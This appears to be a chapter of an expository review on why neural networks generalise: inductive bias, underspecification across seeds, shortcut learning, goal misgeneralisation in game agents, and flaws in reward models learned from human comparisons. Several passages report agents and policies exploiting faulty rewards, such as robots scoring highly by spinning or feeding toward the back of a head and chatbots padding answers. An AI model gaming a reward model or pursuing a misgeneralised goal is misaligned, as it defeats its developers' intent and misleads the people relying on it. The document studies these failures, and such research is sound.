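If simple functions take up most of the space of weights, networks should be able to generalise without gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* with a "guess-and-check" method, which picks all the weights at random and repeats until a network gets every training example right. With few training examples, the guessed networks were about as accurate on new examples as networks trained with gradient descent.

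Guess-and-check works only with very small training sets. A sequence of 16 coin flips has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching 16 given labels. Random networks can do better than coin flips when the labels follow a simple pattern, but each additional example still makes a lucky guess rarer. One guess-and-check test in the paper's conference slides uses 16 training images from two classes of digit. For ten classes and up to 1,000 images, the researchers used other search methods, which also avoid gradients but do not guess blindly.

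In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment and got the same result with a different loss, but not with an architecture they had designed to have no preference for simple functions. They concluded that random weights generalise because of how standard networks turn weights into functions, and that other architectures need not share this property.

Other researchers disagreed about whether guessed networks do as well as trained ones. In a 2024 study described by Pakman and colleagues, Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein used up to 32 training images in two classes and found that guessed networks did worse. They attributed the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues had chosen the initial weights and scaled the loss. Yang and colleagues (2026) used much more data and a different sampling method, and found that typical networks that fit the data often did as well as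 trained ones or better. In one of their examples, this stopped being true once the networks were wide enough.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They used small networks whose weights could only be 1 or −1. They explored the possible weights with a random walk that steered away from levels of accuracy it had already visited often, rather than guessing blindly. From this they estimated how accurate a typical network is on new images if it gets every training image right. The table gives their results for one of three architectures, on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

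| Training images | Digits: typical fitting network | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: typical fitting network | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Both collections have ten classes, so even the typical fitting network does far better than guessing. Gradient descent adds 30 points on digits with 30 training images and 13.5 with 600, and Pakman and colleagues conclude that its advantage generally shrinks as data grow. But scores close to 100% leave less room for a gap. If we count errors instead, the typical network makes 1.7 times as many as gradient descent on digits with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. (It also falls on digits if the comparison is with the more common form of gradient descent,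 which uses a few examples at a time.)

So the architecture accounts for much of the generalisation in these networks and the optimiser for some of the rest, but the trend is less clear than the shrinking gap suggests. It is also unknown how the contributions of architecture and optimiser compare in networks of practical size. Some of Pakman and colleagues' estimates for 600 images took more than 600 hours to compute.

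### Soft preferences and an old theorem

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that none of this requires a new theory of generalisation. In his view, a learner can keep a very large hypothesis space as long as it also has what he calls a soft inductive bias, a preference for some rules over others that the data can override. He thinks it was a mistake to assume that the space must be restricted.

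His main example is a curve made up of powers of x, with a penalty on each coefficient that is larger for higher powers. Suppose the data are the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The line y = x and the cubic y = x³ − 3x² + 3x both fit them, but at x = 3 the line gives 3 and the cubic gives 9. Let the penalty be ten times the square of the coefficient of x, plus a hundred times that of x² and a thousand times that of x³. The line's penalty is 10 and the cubic's is 1,990. Of all the cubics through the three points, the one with the lowest penalty gives 2.94 at x = 3, so it is almost the line. If the next data point is (3, 9), the learner can still switch to the cubic, an option that the oatmeal learner limited to one feature did not have.

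Wilson shows that a polynomial with powers up to 150 behaves much like Zhang and colleagues' networks. It fits orderly data with a reasonable curve, and it can also fit pure noise. So this behaviour isn't peculiar to neural networks.

He also cites a decades-old theorem. It assumes a code, fixed before anyone sees the data, that assigns a string of bits to every possible rule. If a learner then finds a rule whose string is b bits long, the rule's error rate on new examples exceeds its error rate on n training examples by at most √((b ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n), with 95% confidence. The formula does not include the size of the hypothesis space.

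Suppose a network trained on 50,000 photographs with real labels compresses to 8,000 bits. The formula then gives at most 24 percentage points of extra error. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels can't be compressed to much less than the list of labels, which takes about 166,000 bits. For this network the formula gives 107 points, which guarantees nothing. The theorem separates these two cases, which the older measures could not do. Wilson reports that Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used a bound of this type in 2022 to show, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights had an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR10.

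Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such bounds leave out the most important part of the explanation. The bounds are tight only if the rules that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen code, and the theorem holds for any code, including one in which "all emeralds are grue" is short. It therefore doesn't explain why the labels of real photographs fit rules that a network can express briefly. Lotfi and colleagues appeal to real data being highly structured, which is an assumption about the world.

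Wilson seems right that the random-label results are compatible with old mathematics, and Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that this mathematics doesn't explain why the networks' preferences help them generalise. Goldblum and colleagues' compression experiments support the assumption needed to explain it, but only for the kinds of data they tested.

### A network that changes its solution

A network can also switch from one solution that fits its training data to another without any change in the data. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described this in small networks that learned arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Each network trained on part of the table of answers and soon got all of those problems right, but it did badly on the rest. After much longer training on the same problems, it began to get the rest right too. The researchers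 called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

There are 12 × 12 = 144 ways to add two numbers on a clock. A network trained on 72 of these sums can fit them perfectly either by storing the 72 answers or by using the rule of adding and wrapping around. The two solutions differ only on the other 72 sums. The network behaves first as if it had stored the answers and later as if it had the rule. Its architecture and examples are the same at both times, so neither can explain by itself which solution it has, and the length of training must also be part of the learner's bias.

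A common explanation is that a list is quicker to build, but the rule can produce the same answers with smaller weights. Once the network gets every training problem right, its errors barely change the weights, but weight decay keeps shrinking them, which gradually favours the rule. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a network that had learned this kind of addition. They found that it represented numbers as waves, which repeat as clock arithmetic does, and that this mechanism had been forming for some time before the scores on new sums jumped. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, treats this as "hidden progress".

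In this example, the later solution is also the one the researchers wanted. But weight decay favours small weights regardless of what anyone wants. If the wanted rule had needed larger weights than some other rule that fitted the same sums, weight decay would have worked against it.

### A bias that suits photographs

These accounts all agree that networks have strong biases, and there is good evidence that those biases suit many natural tasks, though they suit some tasks better than others. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 in which Damien Teney and colleagues found that a standard type of network is close to the best possible for classifying images but less suitable for tables of data. They also cite Robert Batterman and James Woodward (2025), who think image networks succeed because photographs have particular statistical regularities that these networks are good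 at finding. On that view, success with photographs is no reason to expect success with data that lack those regularities.

It is an even weaker reason to expect a network to learn the rule its designer intends. In these experiments, a network generalises well if it is right about new examples drawn from the same source as the training examples. Wilson's theorem also assumes that new examples come from the same source. In the two-weight model, if every input consists of two equal numbers, the weights (1, 1) and (2.5, −0.5) both get a perfect score on new examples, and no test of this kind can show that they give different outputs for the input (1, −1).

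A preference for simplicity will still favour one such rule over the others, but it may favour the wrong one. *You Are What You Eat* uses a result by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe to compare two solutions in a network's space of weights. The result applies to Bayesian learners, which assign probabilities to all possible weights instead of following gradient descent. With n training examples, a solution's score is approximately n times its average loss, plus its complexity times the natural logarithm of n. The solution with the lower score is more probable. Here, a solution has low complexity if many nearby weights work almost as well.

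Suppose a learner could reach either a simple solution or the one its designer intended, and the intended solution's complexity is higher by 1. If the simple solution's average loss is higher by 0.01, it is still more probable until there are about 650 examples, after which the intended solution is more probable. But if both fit this kind of data equally well, the simple solution stays more probable, and each tenfold increase in the data makes the odds in its favour ten times higher. Collecting more examples of the same kind would then make the learner less likely to reach the intended solution.

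## 2018 to 2022: models with equal test scores that behave differently elsewhere

Such rules can produce the same score on an ordinary test, so researchers check whether trained networks differ by comparing many copies on examples of another kind. In a 2018 study, Noah Weber and colleagues trained 50 copies of a network on an artificial task of replacing symbols. Every copy got more than 99% right on the ordinary test, but on the most variable set of unfamiliar problems their accuracy ranged from near 0% to over 90%. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) cites this study and tested whether the same would happen with natural language.

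### One hundred copies of BERT

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of it on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" implies "She turned to him". All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and were trained on the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of the small final layer that produces the answer. Researchers set random choices like these with a number called a seed.

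In MNLI, when the first sentence of a pair implies the second, the two tend to share many words, so a model could score well by checking for shared words and ignoring grammar. McCoy, Linzen and Ellie Pavlick had built a test called HANS to detect this. It includes pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which contain the same words, but neither implies the other. On these pairs, a model that relied only on shared words would score 0%, and guessing would score 50%.

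| Test | Lowest of 100 copies | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI test | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS pairs where shared words give the right answer | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| HANS pairs where shared words mislead, five types together | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| One type: subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| One type: passives ("The student was stopped by the doctor" and "The student stopped the doctor") | 0% | 1% | 4% |

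None of the copies got more than 4% of the passives right, which shows that they were all biased towards shared words. But the strength of this bias depended greatly on the seed. One copy got every swapped pair wrong and another got two thirds of them right, a difference that could not be predicted from their MNLI scores.

Word overlap isn't a perfect rule even within MNLI. In one pair from the ordinary test, the first sentence says a man left one horse behind and borrowed another, and the second swaps the two horses. All 100 copies got it wrong. The data therefore contain some evidence against relying on shared words, but apparently too little to change what these copies learned. The experiment is good evidence that models trained on the same data can behave differently, but it doesn't prove that they still would with unlimited data of this kind.

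McCoy and colleagues think training can reach many different sets of weights that work about equally well for MNLI, and that small accidents determine which one it reaches. Later work on the same 100 copies supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a 2022 study in which Juneja and colleagues mapped the loss between pairs of copies. The copies that used grammar and those that relied on shared words lay in separate regions of low loss. McCoy and colleagues suggest giving models a stronger inductive bias or more varied training sentences. They contrast the models with children, who end up with similar grammars.

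### Underspecification in a model of an epidemic

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this situation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data from the training source. These models may behave differently on data from elsewhere.

They distinguish underspecification from cases in which the data favour the wrong rule. In 2019, for example, Julia Winkler and colleagues found that a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious moles. The marks reflect the doctor's judgement, so a network that ignored them would do worse on the ordinary test, and we would expect every copy to have the same fault. With underspecification, the intended rule would score as well as the others, so copies can differ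 in whether they learn it.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a standard model of an epidemic. It divides a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who have it and others who have recovered. An infected person stays infectious for D days on average and would infect β people a day if everyone else could catch the disease. There are therefore β × (S/N) × I new infections and I/D recoveries each day. At the start, nearly everyone can catch the disease, so S/N is almost 1 and the number of infected people grows by about (β − 1/D) × I a day. Early case counts can therefore be used to estimate β − 1/D, but not β or D separately.

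| Days infectious (D) | Infections per day (β) | Early growth rate (β − 1/D) | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 4.5% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.5% |

In all three rows, infections at first double about every three and a half days. But in a city of a million, the first epidemic has 300,000 people ill at once and the last has 15,000. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early cases by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D. The two-weight model had the same problem, because its example fixed only the sum of the weights.

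More precise counts of early cases would hardly help. Later counts would help more, because growth slows as fewer people can still catch the disease, but by then the forecast is less useful. It is better to measure how long patients stay infectious, which gives D and therefore β. D'Amour and colleagues note that epidemiologists use outside evidence of this kind.

### A camera the network had not met

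Their main medical example is a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. They took a network pretrained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned it on retinal photographs from the United States and India. They did this ten times, changing only the random starting weights for fine-tuning, then tested the ten networks on ordinary test photographs and on photographs from a type of camera not included in the training set.

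The researchers measured how well each copy ranked patients with the disease above those without it. The copies' scores varied more with the new camera than on the ordinary test. The new camera supplied only 287 photographs, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test, so they checked whether the smaller sample could explain the difference. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

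They also compared two copies' estimates of risk with the share of patients who actually had the disease. The results were almost the same for both copies with each familiar camera, but clearly different with the new one. If a clinic refers everyone above a certain estimated risk, the choice between these two copies could change which patients see a specialist.

The researchers repeated the comparison with 50 copies of a standard image network and 30 copies of a larger one, pretrained on many more photographs. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

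| Photographs | Standard network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The larger network was much more accurate on every test, but its copies did not consistently agree more. They varied less than the standard network's copies on pixelated photographs and more on altered contrast. (The standard network was nearly always wrong there, which left its copies little room to differ.)

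Small differences in score between seeds can be misleading, though. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings each of a smaller and a larger BERT on recognising paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set but an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited supply of such sentences, so most of the apparent difference between its copies was luck with particular test sentences. For the larger BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its copies really did differ. Luck with test sentences can't plausibly explain a range from 0% to 66% on swapped sentences.

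### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many failures of neural networks have a common cause, which they call shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and similar tests but relies on something other than what people meant the network to learn. When two cues predict the label equally well, the network tends to use the one that is easier to learn. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarises evidence that image networks may identify objects by background or texture.

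The two-weight model suggests why. Gradient descent changed the weight with the larger effect on the output more than the other, and stopped changing both once the errors had disappeared. Similarly, a network that eliminates its errors using a cue it learns quickly can leave a cue that takes longer to learn unused.

Copies can also differ in how much they use a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times from scratch, fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and checked whether the 100 models relied on stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between the models' bias and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, while their accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%. Accuracy was only weakly related to stereotyping, so a model didn't need the stereotypes to do well. Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble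 each other, so random differences from pretraining had survived fine-tuning.

A shortcut can remain in the data after the obvious variable is removed. D'Amour and colleagues also studied a network that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. It could rely on the time of day at which staff ordered blood tests, because patients who worry the staff get extra tests outside the morning routine. Training without the recorded times did not lower the network's score, but the researchers could still recover the time of day from the network with 85% accuracy, because other entries in the records carried the same information.

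In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues rewarded a game-playing agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then put it in mazes containing a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. It had mostly learned to follow colour rather than shape, although following either would have earned the same rewards in training. Unlike the copies of BERT, agents trained with different random seeds behaved consistently in these experiments, which suggests that they shared a bias.

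### The coin at the end of the level

Relying on the wrong cue makes an image classifier mislabel pictures, but it may lead an agent to use the skills it learned in training to go somewhere its designers did not intend. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

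Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward was correct, since agents received it only for reaching the coin, but during training, running to the end had always earned the same reward.

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often by testing with an invisible coin, and their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's reward. So the coin had little influence on where the agent went, though it may have had some in the original experiment.

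The failure became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, and rarer still when they did so in more of them. In those levels, the two goals earn different rewards. Shah and colleagues found that scattering the coin over the last fifth of the level during training was enough to produce agents that found coins anywhere.

Variation did not always work so quickly. In another maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. It later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Placing the cheese at random within an area around the corner during training helped only a little until that area was quite large. This may be because an agent that heads for the corner first loses little reward when the cheese is close by.

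*CoinRun* (2023) tried a different remedy. Its agent continued to learn on levels where the coin had moved, without any information about rewards there, and the paper reports that the agent learned the intended goal of getting the coin. Levels without rewards can show an agent that the coin and the end of the level are different things, but not which one is rewarded, so the choice of the coin must have come from the learning method's bias.

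Shah and colleagues also describe a failure that nobody designed. Researchers at DeepMind had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. The agent gained points for visiting the right sphere and lost points for visiting the wrong one. Another player, controlled by a program, often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow that player. When Shah and colleagues replaced this player with one that always used a wrong order, the agent followed the new player too and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

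The agent could see its points falling. But in training, following the other player had always led to the right spheres, so the agent had never needed to learn when to stop following. Shah and colleagues contrast this with a test in which they turned the agent's view upside down. There it got stuck and scored about zero, as incompetent agents tend to, because losing many points takes competence.

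### Wanting the end, or moving right

The CoinRun agent's behaviour in an ordinary level could come from a goal of reaching the end or from a habit of moving right and jumping over whatever is in the way. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adopts the first interpretation, describing the learned goal as "go to the end of the level", and uses the experiment in an argument about far more powerful systems.

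Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was instead trying to reach the wall that had always been next to the coin. They let the agent pass through this wall. An agent trying to reach the wall should stop there or come back, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, it went straight through and kept moving right.

A second part of the network, the critic, predicts future reward and guides learning, while the actor chooses the moves. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. The actor, however, kept going right. The two parts therefore suggest different goals for the agent, with the critic's predictions suggesting that it was to reach the wall and the actor's moves suggesting that it was to go right.

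A better test would use levels where the end is to the left, or where the only route to it starts by going left. An agent with a habit of moving right would run the wrong way, while one pursuing the end would go left. Langosco and colleagues report no such test for CoinRun. Their maze experiment comes closer because each maze is different and the route to the corner has many turns. A habit of moving in one direction would not get the agent there, so "it heads for the corner" explains more in the mazes than "it moves right" does in CoinRun.

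They also tried a formal test of whether a path is more probable for an agent pursuing some goal or for a "device" that only reacts to its immediate surroundings. On a simple grid, the test classed a path to the goal's old location as goal-directed with more than 99.9% probability. But the researchers had constructed these paths themselves instead of taking them from trained networks, and they let the devices see only the next square. A device with a list of moves for every square could follow the same path without any goal, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's useless planners reproduce any behaviour. The test is therefore convincing only to the extent that its limits on what counts as a device are justified.

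Shah and colleagues avoid the problem through their definition of goal misgeneralisation, which requires that a system could easily have done what its designers intended and that its behaviour fits some other goal. It doesn't require a desire, or any representation of the goal inside the system. In one of their examples, they showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sums, each with two unknown letters whose values it had to ask for. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. This fits the goal of asking at least one question, but few people would say that Gopher wanted to ask. It seems more natural to say that it copied the pattern of the examples.

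The difference matters as systems improve. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans by predicting the results of its actions and scoring them with a learned reward model. If the scoring is wrong, better predictions will make the system more competent at pursuing the wrong goal. A system with only a habit of moving right would not become more competent this way, because it doesn't use predictions. To tell which kind of system they have, researchers would need to test whether it represents the goal internally, and whether changing that representation redirects its behaviour in new situations.

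### How far this extends to language models that people use

The game agents were small networks, and BERT and Gopher are much weaker than the language models of 2026. Most of the demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation were also set up deliberately, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such examples are weak evidence of how often it happens. They proposed varying many features that stay fixed in training and counting how many cause failures. In later work on language models, researchers have looked for differences between reward models trained with different random seeds, and for ways to influence what a model learns from ambiguous fine-tuning examples.

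Shah and colleagues' chatbot example shows why ordinary systems are harder to judge. OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT, which it described in 2022, to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but the model gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training contained mostly innocent questions, for which "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would do harm" lead to the same replies.

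But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the advice on stealing. In that case, the model learned correctly from faulty feedback. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that raters had disagreed on such questions. Shah and colleagues therefore leave the case open. To settle it, they would need to know how many harmful questions the training included and which answers the raters had preferred.

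## 2017 to 2026: what reward models learn from limited human comparisons

InstructGPT's raters compared answers rather than writing down a rule for good ones. OpenAI trained a reward model on these comparisons to score answers, then used the scores to train the chatbot. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Several reward models may fit the same comparisons but score other answers differently, and the chatbot learns to produce whatever its own reward model scores highly.

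### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the method to simulated robots and Atari video games. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
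3. Training adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices people have made so far.

With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on the Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons each. The researchers had no reward function for backflips, but they taught a simulated robot to do them with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences*, describes these comparisons as 900 bits of feedback.

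People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. The reward for the rest depended on how the reward model generalised from the clips people had seen. This generalisation could fail if the comparisons came only from the start of training. In one test on Pong, an agent trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept the same rally going indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent's behaviour changes.

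Chatbot developers have people compare two answers to the same prompt instead of clips. They usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the chatbot's starting policy. A simpler method, best-of-n, leaves the chatbot unchanged. The chatbot generates several answers, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

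### Scores that only matter in relation to each other

To turn choices into scores, most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

This is the Boltzmann model of human error with β set to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The difference between two chess players' ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other.

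The formula contains only the difference between two rewards, so adding 5 to every reward changes no prediction. With language models, even adding a different number for each prompt changes no prediction, because raters only compare answers to the same prompt. These shifts do no harm when a chatbot chooses between answers to one question.

Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, which can cause problems when some answers are never compared with each other. Suppose A and B are short answers to a question, and C and D are long ones. Raters compare short answers only with short ones and long answers only with long ones. They choose A over B 73% of the time and C over D 88% of the time. Under the standard Bradley-Terry model, A's reward must then be 1 higher than B's, and C's must be 2 higher than D's. Any reward model with these two differences fits the data perfectly, whether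 it scores the short answers above the long ones or below them.

| Reward model | A | B | C | D | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and short answers start level | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | C |
| Short answers get 10 extra | 11 | 10 | 2 | 0 | A |
| Long answers get 10 extra | 1 | 0 | 12 | 10 | C |

A million more ratings of the same two pairs would not determine whether A or C has the higher reward. If raters also compared A with C often enough to measure how frequently each wins, all four rewards would be determined, except for a constant that could be added to all of them.

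### Accuracy and length

A real reward model computes scores from features of the text rather than storing a separate number for each answer, so it also scores answers nobody has compared. This creates another ambiguity if two features always change together in the compared answers, because the comparisons don't determine how much each feature should affect the score.

Suppose a reward model scores an answer by multiplying its number of correct facts by one weight and its length in hundreds of words by another, then adding the results. In every training pair, one answer has one more correct fact and 100 more words than the other, and raters choose it 88% of the time. The difference in reward must therefore be 2, which determines the sum of the two weights but not their individual values. The table shows the results for a short answer with three correct facts in 100 words and a long, wrong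 answer with none in 500 words.

| Weight on facts | Weight on length | Short, correct answer | Long, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

All three models would get the same score on new pairs like those in the training data. As in the earlier two-weight model, gradient descent starting from zero sets both weights to 1, so the long, wrong answer gets the higher score. A single kind of comparison in which length and accuracy favour different answers would distinguish the models.

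Such a fault is more serious in a reward model than in an ordinary classifier, which might rarely receive an input that exposes it. The policy is trained to find whatever the reward model scores highly. With weights of 1 and 1, another 100 words of padding raises the score as much as another correct fact and is easier to produce. Training therefore tends to make the policy generate the answers on which the candidate reward models disagree.

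### Robots that earned high scores by failing

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used each task's known true reward to generate 52,326 comparisons. They then trained one policy on the reward learned from those comparisons and another on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
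|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

On every task, the reward model scored the bad policy higher than the good one, so reinforcement learning had not failed to optimise the learned rewards.

In the feeding task, most training examples showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. If the spoon's position is measured in centimetres in front of the mouth, with negative numbers for positions behind it, the rules "a smaller number is better" and "closer to zero is better" rank all positions in front of the mouth identically. They disagree about positions behind the mouth, since −10 is smaller than 0 but further from the mouth. The reward model had learned something like the first rule, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

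The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Good examples in the training data were slightly more likely to involve faster movement, and spinning produced far higher speeds than the reward model had seen. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds, the robot did much better. This did not help the feeding robot, because its reward model relied on the position of the spoon in the wrong way, and that input was necessary.

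In these cases, the data contained some evidence against the wrong reward, unlike in the case where accuracy and length were perfectly tied. For the reaching task, removing the irrelevant inputs also slightly improved the reward models' accuracy on new comparisons. But this accuracy poorly predicted how the resulting policy would behave. In some tests, reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that had trained on less data.

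### When a small error is enough

A theorem shows how an accurate reward model can lead to a bad policy. In a post summarising a 2025 conference paper he wrote with colleagues, Lukas Fluri illustrates it with a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A harmful answer can come in many styles, including one that replaces every space with a cat emoji. At least one of these styles will be very rare in the training data.

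Suppose a refusal deserves a reward of 1 and a harmful answer deserves 0. One training answer in 100,000 is a harmful answer in the cat style. A reward model gives these answers a reward of 2 and scores all other answers correctly, so its average error is 0.00002. But a policy that maximises this reward will answer every harmful question in the cat style.

If a bad policy's actions make up less than some small share of the training data, then there is a reward model that makes the policy optimal even though its average error, relative to the range of true rewards, is no larger than that share. If 100 bad policies have no actions in common, the actions of at least one must make up 1% of the data or less, however carefully the developers choose the data. Fluri and colleagues also prove that a penalty for moving away from the starting policy does not generally remove the problem.

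They also show that if the training data cover every possible action, a low enough error guarantees a good policy. The less probable the rarest case is, the lower the error must be, so for a chatbot the required level may be far too low to reach. The theorem is therefore about small errors in practice, and doesn't show that unlimited data with complete coverage would fail to determine the right reward.

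The theorem is a worst-case result. It proves that a bad reward model with a small error exists, but not that training would find it, and Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case. A network biased towards simple rules seems unlikely to penalise harmful answers in every style except one with cats in it. The robot results are still a reason to take the theorem seriously, because ordinary training produced reward models that were accurate on familiar examples but disastrous to optimise. Optimising a policy for high scores may also make errors that are rare in the training data more common.

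### Twenty-five reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether reward models trained on the same comparisons would agree about new kinds of answer. They pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, and fine-tuned each version five times with different random seeds. This gave them 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion weights.

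On familiar comparisons, the 25 models agreed with raters about equally often. At the largest size, they agreed on summaries of Reddit posts 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. On answers from a helpful assistant, they agreed 69.2% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

The reward models diverged when they were used to choose answers or train a policy. When two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time, on both tasks and at every model size. Models from the same run agreed more. They tended to give high scores to the answer that one of them scored highest, while models from other runs scored it significantly lower. Training a policy against one of the models made the models' rankings of the policy's summaries diverge further, especially when the penalty for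 moving away from the starting policy was weak.

This is direct evidence that learners given the same comparisons can end up with different standards, and that the differences begin before anyone collects a comparison. The pretraining seed set both the starting weights and the sample of text each version saw, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

The researchers then averaged the scores of five reward models. If the models make different mistakes, the average should be less vulnerable to any one model's mistakes. They used best-of-n to choose summaries and had a larger reward model compare these with summaries from the starting policy. Summaries chosen by a single reward model of the largest size tested won 85.3% of the time on average. This rose to 87.3% with five models from one pretraining run and to 90% with five from different pretraining runs. Groups from different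 runs also did better when the researchers used them to train policies.

Averaging reward models didn't help with mistakes they shared. About 8% of the assistant answers in the comparisons contained lists, and lists were about equally common in the answers raters preferred and those they rejected. After training against the average of five models, roughly half of the policy's answers contained lists. Summaries became twice as long, although preferred summaries had been only slightly longer than rejected ones. Training against a separate group of models, which had been trained to check whether summaries were faithful to their source, led to short summaries with few numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

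Disagreement between reward models is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence that they are right. In the example of accuracy and length, if a hundred models all put some weight on length, their average score would still reward padding.

### "Freedom" and "love"

If different runs of the same pretraining procedure can lead to different standards, language models from different companies might differ more. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. They recorded the score each reward model gave to possible answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

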